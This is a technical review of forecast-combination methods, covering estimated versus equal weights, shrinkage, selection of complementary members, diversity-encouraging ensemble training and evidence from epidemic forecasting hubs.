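The European Central Bank's survey is often used to test weighting methods. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) compared equal weights with estimated optimal weights, weights based on past performance and several other methods. Few methods beat equal weights for economic growth or unemployment. More did for inflation, but after accounting for the number of methods they had tried, the researchers cautioned against assuming that the improvements would last.

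Radchenko and colleagues used the same survey for a later test covering 16 quarters from 2014 to 2018. About 100 forecasters take part in the survey, and the researchers estimated the first set of weights from at most 58 quarters of data. Many forecasters had skipped quarters, so the researchers estimated each pair's covariance from the quarters both had answered and set it to zero if there were none. The estimated weights for two-year-ahead growth forecasts ranged from −30 to 25.

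The table gives the squared error of each method relative to equal weights, so values below 1 are better.

| Method | Inflation, 1 year | Growth, 1 year | Unemployment, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years | Growth, 2 years | Unemployment, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, no limits | 8.96 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 3.81 | 5.34 | 4.63 |
| Negative weights set to zero afterwards | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
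| Best weights that are not negative | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Some negative weight allowed, with the limit chosen from past data | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Optimal weights without limits did worse than equal weights in five of the six cases, and in four of those their squared error was at least 3.8 times as large. The best non-negative weights beat equal weights in all six. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone also found in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* that optimal weights are workable for this survey, even with many forecasters, if they are positive and sum to one. Allowing some negative weight made little difference for inflation and growth but reduced the error for unemployment.

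These results are encouraging for constrained weights, but they come from a short period. Sixteen quarters contain only about four separate one-year-ahead forecasts and two separate two-year-ahead ones, because the forecast periods overlap. For one-year-ahead unemployment forecasts, the limit chosen from past data cut the error by 54%. The best limit would have cut the error by 80%, but choosing it would have required knowing the outcomes in advance.

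If members share an error that persists from one period to the next, a simpler remedy than negative weights may be to add a fraction of the last combined error to the next combined forecast, as *Corrected Forecast Combinations* proposes. In Bates and Granger's example, the combined errors were strongly correlated over time. Such a correction often improved forecasts more than combining them had.

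### Shrinking and selecting weights

Forecasters can also compromise between estimated and equal weights by averaging the two, which is a form of *shrinkage*. Let G be the gain that the best weights would bring over equal weights, and C the cost of estimating them. If the estimated weights are right on average, and a share λ of the final weights comes from the equal ones, the expected squared error is:

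Error with the best weights + λ²G + (1 − λ)²C

Going halfway (λ = 0.5) gives up only a quarter of the gain (G) and incurs only a quarter of the penalty (C). The best share is C/(G + C), which always does better than either extreme. Forecasters don't know G and C in advance, though, so they have to estimate the share too. In the simulation with six near-copies, the shrinkage rule that Elliott and Liao tested gave a squared error of 1.702. The formula implies that the best share would have given about 1.58, so the rule stayed too close to equal weights. With one redundant member, its error was 1.155, slightly lower than with equal weights.

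Bayesian methods apply the same idea to the covariance matrix. Wang and colleagues describe how Clemen and Winkler combined past data with a prior estimate of the matrix, with the prior estimate counting for less as data accumulate. A forecaster who knows that certain models share code could give them higher correlations in the prior, so the combination would start with less weight on each.

Diebold and Shin's 2019 method has two steps. The first uses LASSO, which estimates the weights with a penalty on the sum of their absolute values and sets some of them to exactly zero. The second shrinks the remaining weights towards equality. If two members are nearly identical, which one the first step keeps may depend on chance, but the choice matters little as long as their forecasts remain similar.

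Another response to the shortage of data is to learn weights from many series at once. *Forecasting large collections of time series* (Li, Li and Kang, 2023) describes methods that predict good weights for a new series from its features. One used 42 features to weight nine forecasting methods and came second in the M4 competition, which had 100,000 series. Another, by Kang and colleagues, used only the differences between the methods' forecasts as features. Wang and colleagues report that it was about as accurate as the leading M4 entries. This approach isn't available to someone forecasting a single quantity with a short history.

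### Equal weights for families

Clemen and Winkler (1986) observe that a simple average treats its members as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes one from another. This assumption fails if we know that nine of ten members belong to one family and the tenth does not. Averaging within each family and then across families uses that knowledge without estimating covariances.

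Suppose that all ten members have an error variance of 1, that the nine relatives' errors have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and that the tenth member's error is independent. The average of the nine has a variance of (1 + 8 × 0.95)/9, or 0.956. If each member gets a weight of 0.1, the ensemble's variance is:

0.9² × 0.956 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.78

If each family gets a weight of 0.5, it is:

0.5² × 0.956 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.49

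The Bates–Granger weights would do no better to two decimal places. Weighting by family raises the effective number of members from 1.3 to 2.0 without changing any member's forecast. An unpredictable shock that affected all ten members equally would add the same amount to both variances, so weighting by family would still be better, though by a smaller percentage.

Weighting by family can backfire if the lone member is poor:

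| Error variance of the lone member | Equal weight per member | Equal weight per family | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.24 | 0.77 |

Weighting families equally does worse than weighting members equally once the lone member's variance exceeds about 2.2, and worse than leaving the lone member out once that variance exceeds about 2.9. Even at a variance of 4, though, the lone member is worth including with a weight of 0.19.

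The method also fails if the models grouped as a family are not much alike. In this example, it helps only if the correlation within the family is above about 0.36. If the correlation were 0.2, the nine models would supply a lot of independent information, so cutting their combined weight from 90% to 50% would raise the variance from 0.24 to 0.32. Forecasters run this risk when they group models by ancestry or company.

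A lone member with half the weight also makes the ensemble more fragile. If a data error makes its forecast 40 too high, the combined forecast rises by 20, compared with 4 under equal weights per member. If the lone member fails to submit, the ensemble loses half its total weight.

Forecasters can guard against a poor family by estimating a weight for each family instead of weighting them equally. For 28 members in four families, this requires estimating 10 variances and covariances instead of 406. By Elliott and Liao's rule, the added error from estimating weights with 52 weeks of data falls from 52% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues describe a similar method, proposed by Aiolfi and Timmermann in 2006, that averages the forecasts within clusters and then estimates a weight for each cluster. However, Aiolfi and Timmermann clustered members by past performance. Members with similar accuracy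 may make quite different errors, and near-copies could end up in different clusters if their past scores differed by chance. To limit a family's influence, the clusters would have to reflect shared errors, or the shared code and data that are likely to cause them.

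## How can complementary members be chosen or trained?

Forecasters can leave out some of the available members, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero, and take an equally weighted average of the rest without further estimates. Turkmen and colleagues prove that, for models that answer true-or-false questions, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, the most accurate members may not make the most accurate group.

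### Accurate members and accurate groups

In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) worked out the best mix of member types in a forecasting group. Members of the same type are equally accurate, and their errors covary more with each other than with the errors of other types. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors covary least with each other should dominate a large group.

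Suppose each type A member has an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. For type B, the variance is 2 and the correlation is 0.1. The covariance between two members' errors is then 0.5 within A and 0.2 within B. Assume it is 0.1 between an A member and a B member. The table gives the error variance of each group's plain average.

| Group size | All A | All B | Best mix | Variance of best mix |
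|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 A | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 2 A | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 2 A, 1 B | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 2 A, 2 B | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 2 A, 3 B | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 3 A, 7 B | 0.33 |
| 28 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 7 A, 21 B | 0.23 |

As in the earlier comparison of two kinds of member, the less accurate type, here B, outperforms the more accurate type, A, in larger groups, in this case those with five or more members. The best group includes both types from three members on, and by 28 members three-quarters of it is type B, which is half as accurate as type A. A leaderboard would rank every A above every B at any group size.

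Budescu, Broomell and colleagues (2015) extended this kind of analysis to forecasters who may be biased. They found that in large groups, diversity in predictions trades off linearly against accuracy, so a fixed amount of one makes up for a fixed loss of the other.

### Small groups of top performers

These results assume that someone knows each type's accuracy and covariances. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed ranking forecasters by past accuracy and averaging the top five, which requires much less information. In simulations and on 90 existing data sets, they found that groups of five were accurate under a wide range of conditions. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, report that groups of about five to 13 did best in that study.

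The rule ignores correlations, yet it can work well because errors are correlated. If 50 forecasters have a typical error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the error variance of their average is 0.61. Averaging any five of them raises it only to 0.68. The top five can therefore beat the whole panel if their error variance is only about 11% below the typical one. If the correlation were 0.2, it would have to be 40% below.

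*The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) tested a similar idea on fantasy soccer, in which millions of people pick real players and score points when those players do well. Smaller groups chosen in advance beat the larger crowd.

As in the earlier leaderboard example, the rule works less well if the top performers all belong to one family. If the top five of the 50 forecasters had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, their error variance would need to be about a third below typical for them to beat the panel.

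### Searching for a group

Greedy forward selection chooses members by their effect on the group's error. It starts with the most accurate member, then repeatedly adds whichever member most lowers the group's past error, and stops when no addition would lower it. In the invented example of weekly deaths, forward selection could start with A, whose squared error is 100. Adding B would raise this to 200 and adding C would lower it to 0, so the search adds C. Adding B would then raise the error to 56, so the search stops.

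Forward selection adds one member at a time, while backward selection starts with all the members and removes one at a time. Either search needs at most about 400 comparisons for 28 members, far fewer than checking every possible group. But these greedy searches can miss the best group. Suppose X has an error variance of 90, Y and Z each have an error variance of 100, X's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with those of each of the other two, and Y's and Z's errors are uncorrelated. Forward selection starts with X, then adds Y, which lowers the error variance of the group's equal-weight average to 76, and then Z, which lowers it to 58. It never tries Y and Z without X, although the average of that pair has an error variance of 50. Backward selection finds the pair in one step by removing X.

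Budescu and Chen instead selected forecasters by marginal contribution, keeping only those who improved the group. Among 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, this did better than weighting people by their own accuracy. However, they measured each contribution against the whole group, and Olsson and Loveday point out that a forecaster's value can change as others leave. For example, if two copies of a good forecaster both have negative contributions, a sequential search would remove one, and the other would then improve the group.

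Olsson and Loveday compared these methods on forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from the US and euro-area surveys of professional forecasters. They ran 30 trials, each with a different combination of region, variable, forecast horizon and period. In the table, a relative error below 1 means the selected group had a lower mean squared error than the whole panel.

| Selection method | Relative error | Trials in which it beat the panel | Average group size |
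|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking on all past quarters | 1.01 | 73% | 2.8 |
| Ranking on the last four quarters | 0.84 | 87% | 2.6 |
| Ranking on the last quarter | 0.84 | 83% | 2.8 |
| Everyone with a positive contribution | 0.89 | 90% | 20.3 |
| Positive contributors, then dropping the lowest one by one | 0.78 | 90% | 8.1 |
| Forward selection | 0.86 | 80% | 1.5 |
| Backward selection | 0.74 | 90% | 10.3 |

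Backward selection did best, with an error 26% below the panel's. But the contribution and search methods used only the previous quarter's results, which are too little data to show whether two people's errors tend to offset each other. The forecasts were also for six months ahead, the current year or the next year, so the outcome of the previous quarter's forecast would usually still have been unknown. Consecutive surveys often ask about the same year. If the researchers used final outcomes as soon as each survey closed, as their description implies, the methods often chose a group using the same outcome that the group was then tested on. The gains would overstate what anyone could have achieved at the time, especially for flexible searches.

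The ranking methods in this comparison averaged fewer than three people, so the results also provide little evidence about the top-five rule. Researchers have also ranked whole groups of models in epidemic hubs and searched for the best team of language models.

### Trimming on the M4 series

Larger tests come from forecasting competitions, whose organisers publish thousands of series with known outcomes. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020) studied why some combinations did better than others in the M4 competition. According to Kang and colleagues, they identified diversity and the robustness of the individual methods as important factors. Their own selection procedure first removes inaccurate forecasts, then those whose errors are highly correlated with others'.

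Wang, Kang and Li (2022), in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, object to applying these screens separately, because an inaccurate forecast may still help the combination. In the earlier example of nine near-copies and a lone member, the lone member improved the best combination even when its error variance was four times theirs. An accuracy screen could remove it and leave only the near-copies for the correlation screen.

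Their alternative considers robustness, accuracy and diversity in predictions together:

1. Hold back the end of each series as a validation period and have every method forecast it.
2. Remove any method whose absolute errors vary unusually widely over that period.
3. Work out which removal would most reduce the squared error of the plain average of the remaining methods, and remove that method.
4. Repeat step 3 until a removal no longer lowers the error by at least 5%, or until two methods are left.

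The paper writes the criterion in step 3 as the members' average squared error minus their ambiguity, which equals the squared error of their average by the ambiguity decomposition. After the robustness check, the procedure is therefore backward selection on the ensemble's squared error.

Wang, Kang and Li tested it on 103,826 series from the M, M3 and M4 competitions, nearly all of them from M4. They compared it with versions based on only one property each. One pool of methods contained up to 15 variants of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average that gives recent observations more weight. The other contained nine methods from several families, including a neural network and some very simple rules. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of the plain average after trimming. This is the average absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast on the historical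 data.

| What the trimming considers | Exponential smoothing only | Several families |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no trimming) | 1.570 | 1.650 |
| Robustness | 1.533 | 1.616 |
| Members' accuracy | 1.519 | 1.516 |
| Distance between predictions | 1.749 | 2.244 |
| All three | 1.518 | 1.516 |

Trimming on all three criteria lowered the error by 3% in one pool and 8% in the other, but trimming on accuracy alone did practically as well. Keeping the most distant forecasts was much worse than not trimming, since many were distant only because they were inaccurate. After trimming, the pool with several families was no more accurate than the pool with one.

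Considering diversity helped slightly more with prediction intervals. In the mixed pool, trimming on all three criteria lowered a scaled interval score by 4.6%, compared with 2.8% for trimming on accuracy alone. On the M3 series, the untrimmed average had a lower MASE for point forecasts than either kind of trimming in both pools.

The paper recommends considering diversity when the ambiguity on the validation data is more than half of the members' average squared error, meaning that the averaged forecast has less than half that error. The evidence for this rule is mixed. Among the series with the highest ratios of ambiguity to average error, selecting for both accuracy and diversity gave a significantly better average rank than selecting for accuracy alone. But where the two procedures chose different groups, the combined one did better on only 50.5% of those series.

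One likely reason for the small benefit is that each validation period is short, from six observations for yearly series to 48 for hourly ones. If one method's forecasts were too high and another's too low over six years, the same may not be true over the next six.

### Learning weights from disagreement

Kang and colleagues avoided this shortage of data by learning from many series at once. They applied eight methods to each series and measured the squared distance between every pair of forecasts, for both the upper and lower limits of the prediction intervals. With 28 pairs and two limits, each series had 56 features. They divided each distance by the total over all pairs to make series with different scales comparable. They then trained a program that builds decision trees to turn these features into weights.

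On the 100,000 M4 series, the resulting combination had a MASE of 1.548. A plain average of the eight methods had a MASE of 1.904, which is 23% higher. FFORMA, the method with 42 features that came second in M4, scored 1.559 when it used the same eight methods. Its average rank was not statistically significantly different from the diversity method's. Adding the 56 diversity features to FFORMA's 42 significantly improved its average rank.

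The plain average was a weak baseline for some of the data. The diversity method lowered the MASE by 9% on monthly series but by 74% on hourly series, from 3.33 to 0.85. Wang, Kang and Li took a plain average of nearly the same methods, plus a neural network, and got a MASE of 1.656 on M4. The diversity method would improve on that average by about 7% instead of 19%.

Kang and colleagues also tried their method on 955 monthly sales series from a North American food manufacturer. It lowered the MASE by 2% and an interval score by 6% relative to the plain average.

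The paper's results aren't direct evidence for complementarity, despite the words "diversity matters" in its title. The program learned the weights by minimising a weighted average of the methods' individual errors. That average doesn't include the ambiguity, so choosing methods whose errors offset each other did nothing to lower it. The program learned which methods tend to be accurate when the forecasts disagree in a particular way. For example, if seasonal methods agree with each other and differ from the rest, the series may be strongly seasonal, and the seasonal methods may deserve more weight.

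### Selecting by mutual information

For yes-or-no questions, Turkmen and colleagues measure what a group offers by its *mutual information* with the truth. This is how much the group's answers reduce uncertainty about the right answer, on average, in bits. Their procedure starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one that brings the most new information. If errors are equally likely on true and false statements, the gain from adding a model is:

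Information in its answer about the truth − information its answer shares with the group's answers + information its errors share with the group's errors

The last term adds to the score when errors are related because it corrects the middle term, which overstates redundancy when models share errors. Here are three candidates to join a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Candidate | About the truth | Shared answers | Shared errors | Net gain in bits |
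|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.28 | −1.00 | +0.72 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time, error correlation of 0.5 | 0.28 | −0.37 | +0.15 | 0.06 |
| Right 60% of the time, independent errors | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

A common selection rule, maximum relevance–minimum redundancy, leaves out the last term. Here it would choose the weak independent model, although the strong correlated one adds about three times as much information.

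Turkmen and colleagues found the same with 12 language models on medical questions. After choosing GPT-5-chat, which was right 83% of the time, the common rule added LLaMA-3.1-8b, which was right only 66% of the time. Their procedure instead added GPT-4.1 and then strong models from three other companies. With five models, its error rate was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On a general knowledge test with 13 models, its error rate with six models was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate.

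These gains are modest. In the runs where the paper lists individual accuracies, the best single model got 16.9% of the medical questions and 15.0% of the general knowledge questions wrong. Using all 13 models on the general knowledge test raised the error rate to about 17%. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 different patterns of answers, and the researchers had only 8,000 examples for learning what each pattern implied.

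Even unlimited data would leave the error floor described earlier. To derive it, the researchers assume that every pair of models has the same correlation and give each model a score on each question:

Score = √ρ × shared difficulty + √(1 − ρ) × individual noise

Both components have a standard normal distribution, and a model errs when its score falls below a threshold τ. For models that are right 80% of the time, τ is −0.84. At any given shared difficulty, the models err independently, so in an infinitely large group the proportion that errs equals each model's probability of erring at that difficulty. The majority is wrong when this proportion exceeds one half, which happens when √ρ times the shared difficulty is below τ. The probability of this is Φ(τ/√ρ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

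No rule does better than siding with the majority. If 70% of the models answer "true", either the statement is true and 30% are wrong, or it is false and 70% are wrong. Questions that 70% of the models get wrong are rarer than questions that 30% get wrong, so the majority is more likely to be right. Only greater accuracy or a lower correlation between the models can lower the minimum error rate.

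### Training members to differ

Instead of searching among finished models, developers can train several together so that their errors offset each other. Liu and Yao proposed *negative correlation learning* for neural networks in 1999. All the networks learn at the same time, and each one's penalty depends on what the others predict. A common form of the loss for member i is:

(forecastᵢ − outcome)² − λ(forecastᵢ − ensemble mean)²

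The second part rewards the member for being far from the ensemble mean, and λ sets the size of the reward. Averaging over the members gives the loss for the whole ensemble, which the ambiguity decomposition lets us write in two ways:

Loss = average squared error of the members − λ × ambiguity

Loss = squared error of the ensemble + (1 − λ) × ambiguity

If λ is 0, each member minimises its own error, as in ordinary training. If λ is 1, the members jointly minimise only the error of their average. If λ is above 1, the loss has no minimum, because the members can always lower it by moving further apart.

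During training, each forecast moves in proportion to (1 − λ) times its own error plus λ times the ensemble's error. Suppose the outcome is 100 and two members forecast 100 and 112, so their mean is 106. The table shows the error each member is trained to reduce.

| λ | Member forecasting 100 | Member forecasting 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

Training leaves the exactly correct member's forecast at 100 when λ is 0, but lowers it to offset the other member's error when λ is 1.

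### How trained disagreement fails

When λ is 1, the loss depends only on the mean forecast, so forecasts of 50 and 150 are as good as two forecasts of 100. Members can therefore add large offsets that cancel without increasing the loss. Alan Jeffares and colleagues showed in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) that neural networks trained together in this way do inflate their apparent diversity. Their disagreements cancel on the training data but don't cancel properly on new data.

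Suppose one member has learned to add 50 and the other to subtract 50, and that on new data each offset varies independently, with a standard deviation of 5. This variation adds 12.5 to the squared error of their average. If one member is missing, the forecast is off by 50. A λ below 1 discourages such offsets, but only weakly if it is close to 1. At λ = 0.95, opposite offsets of 50 add 125 to the loss, compared with 2,500 under ordinary training.

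Training for diversity can also make the members less accurate. Taiga Abe and colleagues studied this in neural network classifiers in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. Encouraging diverse predictions could help ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging diversity often did little harm to ensembles of large networks.

A large network can fit nearly all of its training examples. If every member already gives the right answer to an example, they can disagree more only if at least one of them moves away from that answer. Small networks make more mistakes, so each member has more errors for the others to offset.

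### Proposals for epidemic models

Teams in an epidemic hub build their models separately, so training the models together is difficult. Dudley and Eisenberg propose that a team could instead train its model against the existing ensemble, penalizing errors that correlate with the ensemble's. They also suggest using new data streams and different kinds of model, including simulation-grounded neural networks, which they have helped develop. Every model would still have to beat a naive forecast. They do not test whether any of these changes would improve an ensemble.

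The choice of penalty would matter. Suppose the existing ensemble has an error variance of 64, and a team can submit one of three unbiased models:

| New model | Error variance | Covariance with ensemble's error | Correlation | Best weight | Variance after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to existing members | 100 | 60 | 0.75 | 9% | 63.6 |
| The same model plus random noise | 200 | 60 | 0.53 | 3% | 63.9 |
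| Less accurate, with a new data source | 120 | 40 | 0.46 | 23% | 58.5 |

Adding random noise lowers the correlation a lot but makes the model less useful. A penalty on correlation could therefore reward noise, although the model's own error would count against it. A penalty on covariance would not reward noise, because the covariance stays at 60. The model with a new data source is less accurate than the first, but it is the only one that substantially improves the ensemble.

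A team could also train its model to minimise the error of the ensemble after the model joins. In an equally weighted average of 28 members, if the other 27 were 10 too low on average, the newcomer would have to be 270 too high to correct them, and would then fail any test against a naive forecast. If the others later fixed their bias, the newcomer would make the average almost 10 too high. In an ensemble that takes the median, its extreme forecast would have little effect in either case.

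New data avoid these problems if they help predict something the other members miss. Dudley and Eisenberg also suggest rewarding models for detecting turning points. They propose that hubs publish how much each model improves the ensemble and the correlations between models' errors, so that teams can see which kinds of model are already common.

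## Did diversity improve epidemic forecasts?

Dudley and Eisenberg want hubs to reward diversity because large epidemic ensembles have barely beaten their best members and sometimes lost to them. In the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the ensemble's relative error for deaths was 0.66, against 0.67 for the best single model, UMass-MechBayes. FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting project, uses the median of its teams' forecasts of weekly hospital admissions as its ensemble. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) ranked this ensemble second in 2021–22 and fifth of 17 in 2022–23, not counting a naive baseline.

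These rankings compare the ensemble with the model that turned out to be best, so they don't test whether diversity helped. An ensemble could score worse than its best member and still be better than a less diverse ensemble. To measure the effect of diversity, researchers have to compare ensembles with different members.

### The ensemble against its best member

The table gives each forecast's WIS relative to a baseline that repeats the latest weekly count. The median is across the individual models that Cramer et al. and Mathis et al. evaluated.

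| Relative WIS | COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | Flu admissions, 2021–22 | Flu admissions, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Best single model | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Median single model | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.84 |

The ensemble's score was about 30% better than the median model's in the first two cases, but only 8% better in the third.

The usual reply to the complaint is that nobody knew in advance which model would be best. The best model in 2022–23, a mechanistic model called MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, had scored 1.02 the season before, slightly worse than the baseline, so an official choosing one model on the previous season's results would not have picked it.

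However, that official would have chosen the 2021–22 winner, CMU-TimeSeries, which beat the ensemble again in 2022–23 with a score of 0.67. No other model beat the ensemble in both seasons. This weakens the reply for influenza, although two seasons are too few to show that past winners are usually a better choice than the ensemble.

The ensembles were more dependable than single models. For COVID-19 deaths, only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location. The flu ensemble ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts in both seasons, and in 2022–23 it at least matched the baseline in all 52 jurisdictions.

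But combining models gave little protection when they all missed the same change. Flu admissions rose unusually early and fast in autumn 2022. In the worst week, the ensemble's four-week-ahead 95% intervals contained only 15% of outcomes. From October to January, only one model's 95% intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes. Its name, LUCompUncertLab-humanjudgment, suggests it relied on people's judgement. It submitted too few forecasts for the full evaluation, and high coverage can come from very wide intervals, so this is only weak evidence that a different kind of model would have helped.

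An ensemble can do worse than a very simple forecast. Shandross and colleagues cite a comparison for West Nile virus in the United States, in which a historical average of cases outperformed the ensemble and most of the individual models.

### How many models are enough?

Two studies have built ensembles from every possible combination of the available models. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) used five US data sets: COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths, flu admissions, and visits to doctors for influenza-like illness. They kept models that had made more than 90% of the possible forecasts, which left 15 to 23 per data set. With 23 models, over eight million ensembles are possible. They combined forecasts with an equally weighted median, except for influenza-like illness, where they used a linear pool.

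Every ensemble with more than three members beat the baseline. Larger ensembles were only slightly more accurate on average, but their scores varied much less. For flu admissions, going from four members to seven improved the average score by 2% and shrank the interquartile range of scores by 56.5%.

Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. They studied cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France, on 52 weekly forecast dates from March 2021 to March 2022. In most of these series, forecasts improved most as the ensemble grew from two to four members, then levelled off or improved more slowly. Forecasts of deaths in Poland were an exception and kept improving moderately in larger ensembles. Using the mean instead of the median to combine forecasts made the improvement smoother but gave much the same result.

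This flattening doesn't show that new information would be useless. According to the variance formula for equally good, unbiased members, going from four members to seven should reduce the typical error by these amounts:

| Error correlation | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 2% |

The formula is only a rough guide here because it applies to squared error and a mean. Still, one would expect a gain of 2% from adding members whose errors closely resemble those of the first four. The finding that four to six models are enough therefore applies to pools whose members make similar errors. A model with less correlated errors could add more than the curves suggest, unless most of the correlation comes from outcomes that nobody could have predicted.

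Some of the fall in variability is automatic, because two groups of ten drawn from 12 models must share at least eight members, so their scores can't differ much. But Becker and colleagues also saw variability fall among small groups, where some ensembles had no members in common. Extra members therefore help protect a hub from ending up with a poor ensemble when it can't tell whether its volunteers form a good group.

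Results from RespiCast, a hub that the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023, fit this view. In *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*, Gozzi, Gioannini and colleagues (2026) evaluated two winters of forecasts for 26 countries. The ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds. It did relatively worse in some weeks, which Gozzi and colleagues attribute partly to fewer teams taking part. Noisier data, reporting delays and the course of the epidemics probably contributed too, so we can't tell from these weeks how much ensemble size mattered.

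### Choosing a group by its past score

Fox and colleagues also tested whether past scores could identify good ensembles by comparing two methods on later forecasts. One method ranked the models individually and took the top few. The other scored every possible group of a given size and took the best.

| Result on later forecasts | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Top individuals beat random groups of the same size | 63% of the time | 33.1–87.2% |
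| Best past group beat random groups of the same size | 87.9% of the time | 70.9–99.7% |
| Best past group beat the top individuals | 89.8% of group sizes | 66.7–100% |
| Improvement in score over the top individuals | 6.1% | 1.3–11.9% |

A group chosen at random would beat other random groups about half the time, so choosing models by individual rank helped only modestly. At the low end of its range of results, this method did worse than choosing at random. This could happen if the top models resembled each other, as in the earlier example of a leaderboard filled by one family.

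Both methods used the same past forecasts, so changes in the models' accuracy should have hurt both. Scoring whole groups still worked better, which suggests that some models combined well for reasons that individual scores missed, and that this persisted into the later period. This is evidence of complementarity, but it doesn't show what made the members complementary, because Fox and colleagues didn't report the groups' error correlations or mix of methods. A group might have done well because opposite biases cancelled, or because overconfident members offset underconfident ones.

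The percentages may also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they summarise a very large number of overlapping groups, and three of the five data sets cover the same pandemic in the same country.

The practical gain was smaller than one might expect from the 87.9% figure. The group of four models that had performed best in the past did about as well as the hub's published ensemble, which included every eligible submission and so used far more models. Selecting more than four often made the forecasts worse.

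### Testing mixed methods and distant predictions

Becker and colleagues tested the effect of diversity more directly. They used information from the teams to label each model as mechanistic, semi-mechanistic or statistical, then compared ensembles of a single type with ensembles that contained at least two types.

Few models had forecast every week. The researchers therefore required each model to have forecasts for at least half the study period. They also required each group's members to be available together for at least half of it. They compared any two ensembles only on the dates that both covered, since an ensemble active mainly in quiet weeks would otherwise have looked better than it was. They expressed each score relative to the median of all available models.

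The mixed ensembles did no better overall than the single-method ones. Their scores covered much the same range, especially when ensembles had more than two members. The distance between members' predictions also showed no clear relationship with the ensemble's performance.

The comparison of methods could easily have missed a small benefit from diversity. Suppose a country has 12 models, four for each of three methods. Only 12 of the 220 possible groups of three, and three of the 495 possible groups of four, would use a single method. Becker and colleagues showed results only where they had at least ten ensembles of each kind, and they warn that the single-method samples were small. The single-method ensembles also share members, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

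The label "mixed" also covers ensembles with little variety, such as four statistical models and one mechanistic model. If errors had a correlation of 0.6 within types and 0.5 between types, this ensemble's typical error would be only 2.4% lower than that of five models of one type. That difference would be hard to see when scores vary widely from ensemble to ensemble.

Becker and colleagues contrast the result for distance with the ambiguity decomposition. But they don't describe adjusting for the members' accuracy, and the decomposition doesn't apply to the WIS or a median. If three members forecast 90, 100 and 110, changing 110 to 200 makes the predictions much more diverse but leaves the median at 100.

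The result still matters to hub organisers, who might otherwise recruit teams by type of method. In this pool, they could not have used either the method label or the distance between forecasts to predict which groups would do well.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Becker and colleagues also tried selecting, on each date, the three, five, eight or ten models that had performed best in each country over the previous four weeks. They combined these using means and medians, either weighting the models equally or giving more weight to those with better scores. Averaged across countries, most versions scored close to the ensemble of all models. For deaths, selection more often made the forecasts worse. The clearest improvement was for cases in Poland with a weighted median, but nothing distinctive about the models or weights there explained it, so it may have been chance.

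This doesn't contradict Fox and colleagues' main result, because Becker and colleagues never selected whole groups by their past scores. Both studies found individual scores to be a weak guide. The benchmarks also differed, since the 87.9% figure comes from comparisons with random groups of the same size, while the European study compared its selections with the full ensemble. Neither study found that selection consistently improved on a full hub ensemble.

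The European selection also had much less data. Four weeks of forecasts for one and two weeks ahead give about seven scores per model in each country, since the outcome of the latest two-week forecast is still unknown. Fox and colleagues averaged scores over many locations and chose periods in which each epidemic had risen and fallen at least twice. A model that does well only while cases are rising can lead a four-week ranking just before a peak, but it is less likely to lead a ranking that covers both rising and falling cases.

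The choice between median and mean can't explain the difference, because both studies relied mainly on medians.

The pools of models may have mattered more. Becker and colleagues note that their pool included neither near-identical models nor clearly poor ones, so they can't rule out that near-copies do harm or that selection helps when some models are consistently bad. US hubs have had both kinds of model. Among the 21 individual models in the 2021–22 flu evaluation, four were versions of one model from the same laboratory, and all four scored at least 30% worse than the baseline. The clusters of errors in the US Hub's case forecasts also suggest a large family of models. Removing redundant or poor models could help more in such a pool.

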